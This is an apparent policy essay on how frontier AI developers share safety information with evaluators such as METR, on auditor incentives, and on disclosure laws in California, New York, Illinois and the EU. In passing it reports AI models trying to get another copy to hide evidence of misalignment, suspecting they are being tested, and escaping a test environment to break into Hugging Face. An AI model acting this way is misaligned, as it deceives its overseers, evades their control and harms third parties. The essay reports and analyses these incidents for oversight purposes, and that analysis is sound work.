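METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. From these it concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

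OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this reassuring because monitoring that caught these fairly open forms of misbehaviour would probably also catch more dangerous ones, and because OpenAI had been willing to report what it caught. METR partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, although OpenAI's disclosure in May had shown that it did not always manage to follow it.

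METR accepts that, by this argument, it may worry more if future models misbehave much less, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Better training could also explain the drop. METR thinks that nobody can tell which explanation is right with a traditional evaluation before release, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The terms of METR's OpenAI evaluation were stricter than those of the four-company pilot a few months earlier. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. Both sides understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned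 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A right to block publication matters even if the company never uses it, because a reader who sees a reassuring conclusion cannot know whether a worrying one would have appeared. METR could still have published anything based only on public information, but the private information made its conclusions stronger.

### From volunteers to a mandate

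All these developers could have refused. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The 12 produced in partnership with developers all covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and had no company involvement. Other organisations also evaluate models, but METR's list suggests that experience of voluntary sharing is narrow.

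Letting companies leave silently makes the selection worse. Suppose ten companies join a study, and the evaluator would find something worrying at three of them. If two of those three leave silently, the published study covers eight companies and reports a problem at one, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers cannot hold the departures against the companies because they do not know about them. Nobody outside the METR pilot can tell whether this happened there. A legal duty to take part, with no option to leave, would remove the problem, and the evaluator would no longer have to offer restraint in return for access.

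But a mandate might not produce information of the same quality. Much of what METR and Redwood learned came from follow-up questions, which staff answered because the company wanted the review to go well. A company under compulsion could disclose only what the law required, so an unwilling developer would probably be less helpful than the volunteers were. A mandate may also uncover more faults than the voluntary cases suggest, if companies with worse practices are less likely to volunteer.

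A developer that reports its own mistakes also risks bad publicity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* drew on Anthropic's findings, including the estimate that the model privately suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness but accused the company of "inadequate processes" in a headline, while OpenAI, which had not yet disclosed its own error, received praise. Developers that look hardest for mistakes will seem the most careless if outsiders judge them by how many they admit.

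This is weak evidence that publicity discourages candour. Critical articles don't show that Anthropic lost customers or influence, and OpenAI published its error the month after Anthropic did, when it could expect similar criticism. But outsiders don't see the errors that companies find and don't disclose, so the known cases can't show how often fear of criticism keeps companies silent.

OpenAI made its discovery by searching through old training runs, a search that nobody outside the company knew to ask for. The case for a mandate that treats self-reported flaws leniently is therefore strong here. Leniency would be harder to justify for a developer that kept repeating an error it had already reported.

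None of these cases shows whether sharing makes developers train their models more carefully. OpenAI built its detection system and Anthropic fixed parts of its argument after METR's comments, but nobody knows what either company would have done without outside scrutiny. To measure the effect on training effort, researchers would have to compare similar developers with and without a duty to share, or the same developers before and after one took effect. Even then, the results would be very uncertain, because there are so few frontier developers and they all change their methods quickly.

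METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Complete training records would be a more valuable target than the answers and model access that METR has mostly received.

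## Will auditors and regulators act on what they are given?

METR depends on the companies it evaluates to give it access voluntarily, and an auditor hired by a developer also depends on that developer for income. Outsiders cannot easily see how hard an auditor looked, so auditing has its own moral hazard problem.

### Auditors who work for the companies they audit

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire certified auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

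*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

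The researchers and the regulator then randomly chose half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The plants had to use an auditor chosen at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour.

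The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most. Rechecking is also easier for pollution than for AI training. The engineers could return to the same chimney a few weeks later, but a second audit team could recheck a training run only if the developer had kept the records.

### Who checks the auditor?

Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, compare two ways of overseeing auditors. American accounting firms used to review each other's work, until a law of 2002 gave a public inspector the job for companies listed on the stock market. In the model, half of all projects are bad. The auditor chooses its effort $\beta$, which is the chance that it recognises a bad project, and otherwise gives a clean opinion. An overseer can then check clean opinions. Let $a$ be the chance that it discovers a bad project the auditor missed, in which case the auditor loses $L$. If effort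 costs the auditor $k\beta^2/2$, its best choice is

$$\beta = \frac{L}{2k}\,a.$$

The auditor makes an effort only because a public inspector or an expert reviewer may check its work. The inspector commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts, while the reviewer decides afterwards, using a private signal about whether the project is bad. Without a useful signal, the reviewer has little reason to check, because most clean opinions are correct. The auditor expects this and does less.

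A better signal affects checking in two opposite ways. The reviewer can concentrate on the clean opinions that look wrong, so a careless auditor is more likely to be caught and works harder. But a reviewer who expects the auditor to work harder checks less, whatever the signal shows. Gao and colleagues prove that the first effect is stronger, so a better signal always increases the auditor's effort.

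The table shows the model's solution for one set of made-up numbers. Checking costs the overseer $ca^2/2$, an undiscovered bad project costs it $0.8c$, and $L$ is $0.8k$. The last column is the sum of the two costs, in units of $c$.

| Overseer | Chance of catching a miss | Auditor's effort | Projects that are bad and undiscovered | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no useful signal | 37% | 15% | 27% | 0.278 |
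| Inspector who commits | 48% | 19% | 21% | 0.272 |
| Expert with a perfect signal | 80% | 32% | 7% | 0.163 |

Commitment makes the auditor check more, but the effort of the extra checking offsets most of the benefit. An expert who learned the truth 5% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would do about as well overall. The expert would have to learn the truth roughly 27% of the time to miss as few bad projects as the inspector does. The case for commitment is therefore stronger for a regulator that cares mainly about public harm. It is also stronger when checking is expensive, as it is for frontier AI.

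Gao and colleagues do not account for reviewers doing each other favours. An expert who reviews a colleague today may have that colleague as a reviewer next year. Few people can audit frontier training, so this omission probably makes peer review look better than it would be in AI.

### Collusion between auditor and developer

In the model by Gao and colleagues, an auditor may be lazy but never lies. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models an auditor who can make a secret deal with the manager of the audited company. If the manager faces a harsher punishment, he will offer a larger bribe to avoid it. This makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest, so the harshest possible punishment is no longer the best policy.

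Suppose a finding would lead to a fine of 100 for the developer. The developer would pay the auditor up to 100 to hide the finding, so the regulator would have to offer the auditor at least 100 to report it. Doubling the fine would double this minimum reward.

Kofman and Lawarree find that the best contract may include random audits by outsiders, who cost money but never collude. Let $r$ be the chance that an outsider repeats the audit and finds what the auditor buried. The developer then pays the fine $F$ after all, and the auditor loses $A$, for example because it loses its licence. The two of them gain nothing from a deal if

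$$r(F + A) \ge F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \ge \frac{1-r}{r}\,F.$$

If outsiders repeat one audit in five, as in Gujarat, the auditor must stand to lose four times the developer's fine, or an amount equal to the fine if they repeat half. A fine on a frontier developer could easily exceed the value of the audit firm, so the regulator would need to repeat a large share of audits.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a regulator that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to pay both a reward for refusing bribes, even though the honest ones would refuse anyway. Preventing all collusion may then cost more than tolerating some, but every corrupt auditor weakens deterrence.

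A developer can influence an auditor without offering cash, by renewing its contract, giving it early access to the next model, or hiring its staff. A rule that only stopped auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit would still allow all these favours.

### How to pay auditors

A government might try to motivate auditors by paying for each violation they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why this can fail. Its model has 50 private inspectors and 50 AI companies. A good inspector spends 1 unit more than a poor one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a poor one catches none. Companies see which kind of inspector they have before they decide how careful to be.

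The paper compares this *bounty* with a *vigilant incentive*, in which the government pays every inspector but takes the money back from any that missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2 in both schemes, its formulas give the following profits.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good inspector | Bounty: poor inspector | Vigilant: good inspector | Vigilant: poor inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
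| Careful only if the inspector is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If a good inspector deters companies from being careless, it finds no violations and earns nothing, however large the bounty is. In the earlier example of high- and low-stakes runs, an auditor that kept the fines did have a reason to audit careful developers, but only because 10% of careful runs still had a flaw.

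The vigilant incentive rewards a good inspector for deterring violations. It is weakest in the last row, where companies are careful whatever the inspector does and a poor inspector earns more than a good one. Inspection standards can then slip until careless companies return. The journal version, Bova et al. (2024), also reports smaller benefits with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and frontier AI has fewer than 10.

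The scheme also assumes that the government discovers every violation inspectors miss. Suppose it discovers only a share $m$ of them. When companies are careful only under a good inspector, being good then pays an inspector $1.2m - 1$ more than being poor. This is positive only if the government discovers more than 83% of missed violations. If it discovered one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10. AI harms can take years to appear, so waiting for incidents would probably reveal too few missed violations. Random rechecks work faster, and the Gujarat system combined them with guaranteed pay and rewards for accuracy.

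### When there is too much to read

Honest and well-paid reviewers can still run out of time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models staff who check the output of AI systems. As work piles up in the model, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so the staff start checking only the items most likely to contain an error. A regulator that received more training records without more staff would probably do the same.

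Penalties for omissions can increase the amount of material regulators receive. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows that when banks face excessive fines for failing to report money laundering, they report too much, and the authorities may learn less from the larger number of reports. An AI developer that feared a fine for any omission might likewise send every log it had.

However, the number of reports can rise without their quality falling. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities had followed up the inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

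Regulators could use AI to sort the files. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that when people have to review whatever the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as missed violations. For example, if 100 of 10,000 files reveal a serious problem and staff can read only 200, they can be sure of reading all 100 only if the AI flags every one of them and at most 100 other files.

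| Serious files flagged | Other files flagged | Total flagged | Serious files that staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 585 | about 31 |
| 100% | 5% | 595 | about 34 |
| 90% | 1% | 189 | 90 |

Making the AI catch every serious file barely helps, because staff can read only a third of the files it flags. Cutting false alarms to 1% almost triples the number of problems staff find.

In the model by Jin and colleagues, a company that the regulator catches can also redesign its product so that the regulator has to detect the violation again. A modest investment in monitoring may then produce more cases without reducing harm. The company stops redesigning only when the investment exceeds a certain threshold. Similarly, a developer told about one faulty grader might fix it and leave the same fault in others. The regulator would do better to ask how the fault arose and require the developer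 to check every grader for it.

### What developers learn from missed audits

Missed audits can also encourage a company to break the rules. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), a company doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or short of resources. Both kinds sometimes miss audits, but an inspector short of resources misses them more often, so each missed audit makes the company more confident that it has that kind. Eventually the company may break the rules even though a functioning inspector would be trying as hard as it could. Lukyanov calls this a *capacity trap*.

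In his numerical example, a weak inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one audits 80% of the time at full effort. The table shows how likely the company thinks an audit is if it initially considers both kinds equally likely and expects full effort. The last column applies his formulas to a system with the same average but a higher minimum.

| Missed audits in a row | Audit rates of 2% and 80% | Audit rates of 12% and 70% |
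|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 15% | 27% |
| 2 | 5% | 18% |

With the example's payoffs, a company that considers only its immediate gain breaks the rules once the expected chance falls below 22%. The chance falls that low after one missed audit in the first system and after two in the second. This is a reason to guarantee a regulator a minimum level of staff and funding rather than let its budget swing between generous and very small.

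Far-sighted companies are harder to tempt, because a detected violation ends the relationship and all future profits. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits will still lead them to break the rules. In his example, 61 missed audits in a row guarantee this for an impatient company, and 9,892 for a very patient one. These are upper limits, so companies might start breaking the rules much earlier. The threat is also weaker for a frontier developer than in the model, because the developer would usually survive a penalty.

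A completed audit can restore a developer's expectation of future audits, even if it finds nothing. After two missed audits, one completed audit would raise the expected chance of another from 5% to about 51%, again assuming full effort. But the developer has to know that the audit took place. A regulator that reads training records without saying so might look the same to the developer as one that never opened them, so it should tell the developer when it has finished a review.

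Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) give a reason for more optimism. In their model, inspections produce data that help the monitor decide where to look later. The monitor stays vigilant to collect these data, and violations fall. This would help a regulator whose staff have time to inspect but little immediate reason to do so, though not one that lacks the staff.

### Who should receive what?

A regulator can reduce its workload and protect secrets by sending different information to different recipients. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) compares disclosure to the public, independent auditors, expert agencies and courts. It mainly covers systems that make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to choose, so the table adapts its comparison to frontier training.

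| Recipient | Leakage of trade secrets | Risk of gaming | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Certain, since rivals can read everything | High, since attackers can study the safeguards | Broad, but few people can interpret training logs | Can criticise, stop buying, vote or sue |
| An auditor under confidentiality | Limited, though its staff may later join a rival | Low | Potentially high | Can report faults but usually cannot order changes |
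| A government body | Limited, but files from several developers would attract thieves | Low | Often scarce | Can demand answers, fine or delay a release if the law allows it |

*Gaming* here means using knowledge of a system to get an undeserved result. For example, a criminal might use a published description of a safeguard to get around it, or a developer that knew an auditor's exact test questions might train its model on the answers.

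Cofone and Strandburg regard public disclosure as the ideal but accept that secrecy is sometimes justified. They object to treating secrecy as all or nothing. A reason to keep information from rivals doesn't justify withholding it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and a secret in one part of a system doesn't justify hiding the rest.

They propose *staged disclosure*. A company first publishes information that is of little use to rivals or people trying to game its system, above all the system's error rates and how they differ between groups of people. If the errors are frequent or uneven across groups, the company has to justify them. If it can't, it must disclose more, perhaps only to an auditor or agency. A company that has never measured its errors fails at the first stage. With staged disclosure, a company can't keep everything secret just by pointing out that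 some of it is valuable.

Developers have good reason to be cautious. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that disclosure can discourage investment if rivals copy the results, and that a secret system is sometimes the best one available. They think a company would lose little by describing the data behind a hiring algorithm, but the mix of training data is among frontier developers' most closely guarded secrets. A leak also can't be undone. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with five people and 39% with 50. Developers can therefore reasonably insist on small audit teams and secure access, but neither the risk of copying nor the risk of leaks justifies refusing an audit.

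Staged disclosure also suits frontier AI less well than hiring. A hiring system makes thousands of similar decisions, so its error rates are informative, but a frontier model's most serious faults may be too rare to show up in any published figure. And if poor first-stage results bring closer scrutiny, a developer has a reason to look less hard for faults, as it does under other disclosure duties. The regulator could reduce both problems by also choosing some developers at random for the later stages, regardless of their first-stage results.

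For frontier training, the public could receive test results, the scope and conclusions of each audit, and a general description of anything the developer removed. A small team of auditors chosen and paid by the regulator could receive logs, grader inputs and decision records. The regulator would receive the findings and could demand the underlying files when it doubted them. It would need fewer experts than if it read everything, but still enough to repeat a random share of the audits.

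## What do current laws require developers to share?

The four main laws that require frontier developers to share safety information are those of California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act. None of them routinely gives regulators the training logs, grader inputs or decision records that would show how carefully a developer trained its model. Illinois goes furthest in scheduling audits in advance, and the EU's regulator has the strongest powers to check what developers tell it.

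The table shows the rules for the largest developers as of December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| What developers must share | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit report | Training data summary and technical documentation; for the most advanced models, also risk and incident information |
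| Who receives it | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and a new office in the financial regulator | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general | The public (summary only), the AI Office, and companies that build on the model |
| Can the recipient check it? | Only through general investigative powers | The same, though the office can add reporting rules | The auditor can; the state gets a redacted report | Yes, by demanding documents and evaluating the model |
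| Are audits fixed in advance? | No | No | Yes, every year | No, the AI Office decides case by case |
| Maximum fine for silence or falsehood | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What the state laws have in common

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and their strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks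 from using their models internally.

Most of this information is about risk rather than how much care developers took. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase. But neither law requires developers to show how much care they took.

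The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In New York and Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a *critical safety incident* only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The errors that exposed reasoning text to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not meet either definition.

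All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were also reasonable. The reasonableness requirement is useful because a developer that assured the public about its graders without checking them might be sincere but would struggle to show that its statements were reasonable.

An earlier version of California's law would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law still protects whistleblowers, who can contradict a false statement when no auditor is checking. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a critical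 first step.

New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says negotiators removed it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final law lets the new office add reporting requirements later. The office could use this power to ask for training records, but developers cannot know whether it will, so the power has little effect on how careful they are today.

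### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including whether it has followed its own published framework.

The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can insist that auditors work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results.

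The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the state.

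Illinois's audit schedule limits regulatory opportunism because the state cannot quietly skip an audit to save money, and a developer that keeps better records is not audited more often than its rivals. Like New York, Illinois also charges developers for the cost of administering its act, which should protect the agency from the budget swings that weaken other regulators. But the attorney general still decides whether to sue after a bad report, so the state has not committed to penalizing developers that do poorly in an audit.

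How much the audit reveals about training depends largely on what the developer promised. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but it doesn't mention graders or training data. If a developer promises that staff will check what each grader receives, the auditor needs the training logs to verify this, but a developer that promises only to follow good practice can argue that the logs aren't necessary. Developers can be fined for breaking a promise, so they have a reason to make vague ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several already do, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

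The auditor's independence is also limited. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The ban on pay tied to results removes the most obvious pressure, but a developer can still decline to rehire a strict auditor. Unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer. The act also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits.

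The state would also find it hard to judge the auditor's work. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes, the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer decides what to remove, within limits, and must describe the kind of material it removed and why. But the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them. The developer must also keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist for a later investigation.

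Supporters and critics disagree mainly about timing. Technology groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that there is time to develop these by 2028, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Without an agreed safety standard, an auditor can still check whether a company did what it promised, but a clean report would not show that the company had promised enough.

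### What a $1 million fine is worth

Suppose care reduces a developer's chance of committing a violation by 40 percentage points, and the state detects every violation and imposes the maximum first penalty. The fine alone then justifies spending at most

$$0.4 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$400{,}000$$

on care. If the state misses some violations, the amount falls in proportion.

| Chance that the state detects and fines a violation | Most that care is worth, first violation | Most that care is worth, later violation |
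|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| 25% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $60,000 |

California's original maximum fine of $10 million would have justified amounts ten times those in the first column. The current maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

Even so, the risk of the fine could justify cheap precautions. The couple of person-weeks that Redwood Research had in mind for checking Anthropic's graders should cost well under $100,000. But the fine is far too small to justify delaying a major release. It may not even justify a thorough audit, since an audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels costs $1 million or more. A developer that considered only the fine could save money by skipping such an audit once, but not by skipping a second one,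 which would risk a $3 million penalty. Illinois may accept a cheaper audit.

The calculation also assumes that carelessness leads to a violation. Under the state laws, a developer that trains a model carelessly violates the law only if it also breaks its own framework, makes a false statement or fails to make a required filing. If its framework has no rule about graders, neglecting them doesn't increase its expected fine.

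Several violations in the same training run could bring several fines, but it is unclear how a court would count them. Illinois and New York also fine developers $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, for failing to file a basic disclosure statement. That statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so the penalty has little to do with training.

### Sanctions beyond the fine

Other laws can add much larger costs, and Illinois and New York both expressly preserve remedies under existing law. If each violation had a 1% chance of leading to a court order that cost the developer $1 billion, the expected penalty would rise by $10 million. Care that cut the chance of a violation by 40 percentage points would then be worth another $4 million, ten times the spending that the fine alone can justify.

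In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns an attack in July in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky.

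Disclosure laws are supposed to reveal the kind of hidden carelessness alleged in this case. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). To prove this, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew and did before the attack.

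An investigation can force a developer to hand over some of that evidence. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. But the state also accuses the company of stonewalling. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

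The suit may also discourage candour, since it draws partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose, and developers could conclude that voluntary reports give prosecutors evidence. But they could also conclude that withholding information makes matters worse, because Bonta cites OpenAI's lack of transparency as a further reason for concern. Their response will depend partly on whether courts and regulators treat self-reported incidents more leniently, which none of the three state laws guarantees.

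The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating as well. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Unlike a framework, testimony can reveal how staff made decisions. But the FTC is using its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices, so developers could not have known before training which records it would want.

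### The EU's power to check

The AI Act covers all providers of *general-purpose AI models*, its term for models that can do many kinds of task. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they must prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Annex XI of the act lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the computing power used. Of the four laws, only the AI Act expressly requires developers to describe their training to others. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

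A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The company behind Grok signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the legal obligations.

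The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing access to the European market would probably cost a developer far more than the maximum fine.

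The fines are much larger than in the United States. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €600 million, so care that cut the chance of a violation by 40 percentage points would save up to €240 million in expected fines if detection were certain. The 7% maximum that Fryer cites doesn't apply to breaches of these duties. At 3%, a lie worth 1% of revenue is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above one in three, rather than the one in seven that a 7% fine would require.

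Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the same maximum fine applies whether a provider ignores a formal request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation, so a developer can't lower the maximum by staying silent instead of lying. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. But that would test the finished model, and a developer that had kept few training records would have few to hand over.

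The main weakness is that the AI Office doesn't have to inspect a given share of developers and can choose how severely to punish them. It has few staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Political pressure could also influence the office's choices. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". According to Soares, researchers and campaign groups told the Commission that the whole system's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate.

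The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, about three weeks after it gained its powers. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training data summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Scrutinizing the companies that stayed silent gives developers a good incentive to share information.

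### Training data summaries before and after enforcement

Developers have had to publish a summary of training content for new models since August 2025, but no one could enforce this duty or impose penalties until a year later. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

The leading companies mostly ignored the mandate to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each published only about a paragraph on the data behind their new models, although all three had signed the Code of Practice. By March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had reviewed five full summaries, four of which passed. Most of the five came from small open-source developers, and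 none came from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Small teams managed to comply, so cost can't explain the difference. But these teams may also have had less to lose, because many open-source developers describe their data anyway and face fewer copyright claims. Open Future suggests that the large companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first, and that they may have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

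Developers published more summaries around the start of enforcement. By mid-July 2026, Maynard, who compiles the summaries on a personal website, had found them for 11 models, including models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The count in the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December.

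| | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models covered stayed about the same because developers had released more models and the researchers had identified more that they thought needed a summary. The models listed as missing one include 14 from Google, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers describe their list as preliminary. Some of the gaps may not be violations, since one summary can cover closely related models, and the researchers may have missed some summaries because the documents were very hard to find.

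Enforcement seems to have led companies to publish documents faster than it led them to disclose useful information. In the December tracker, every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's two did slightly better on usefulness, with a C. The August review found that many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the official template calls for the most heavily used ones. Some statements were too hedged to commit the company to anything, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content.

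This looks like what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance, and the Commission's approach makes such compliance easier. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content of the summaries, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent scientists. If a summary omits an important source, the omission may therefore go unnoticed unless an outsider already suspects it.

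A separate California law on training data had a similar result. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions that kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary". Companies can comply fully with such a requirement without revealing much.

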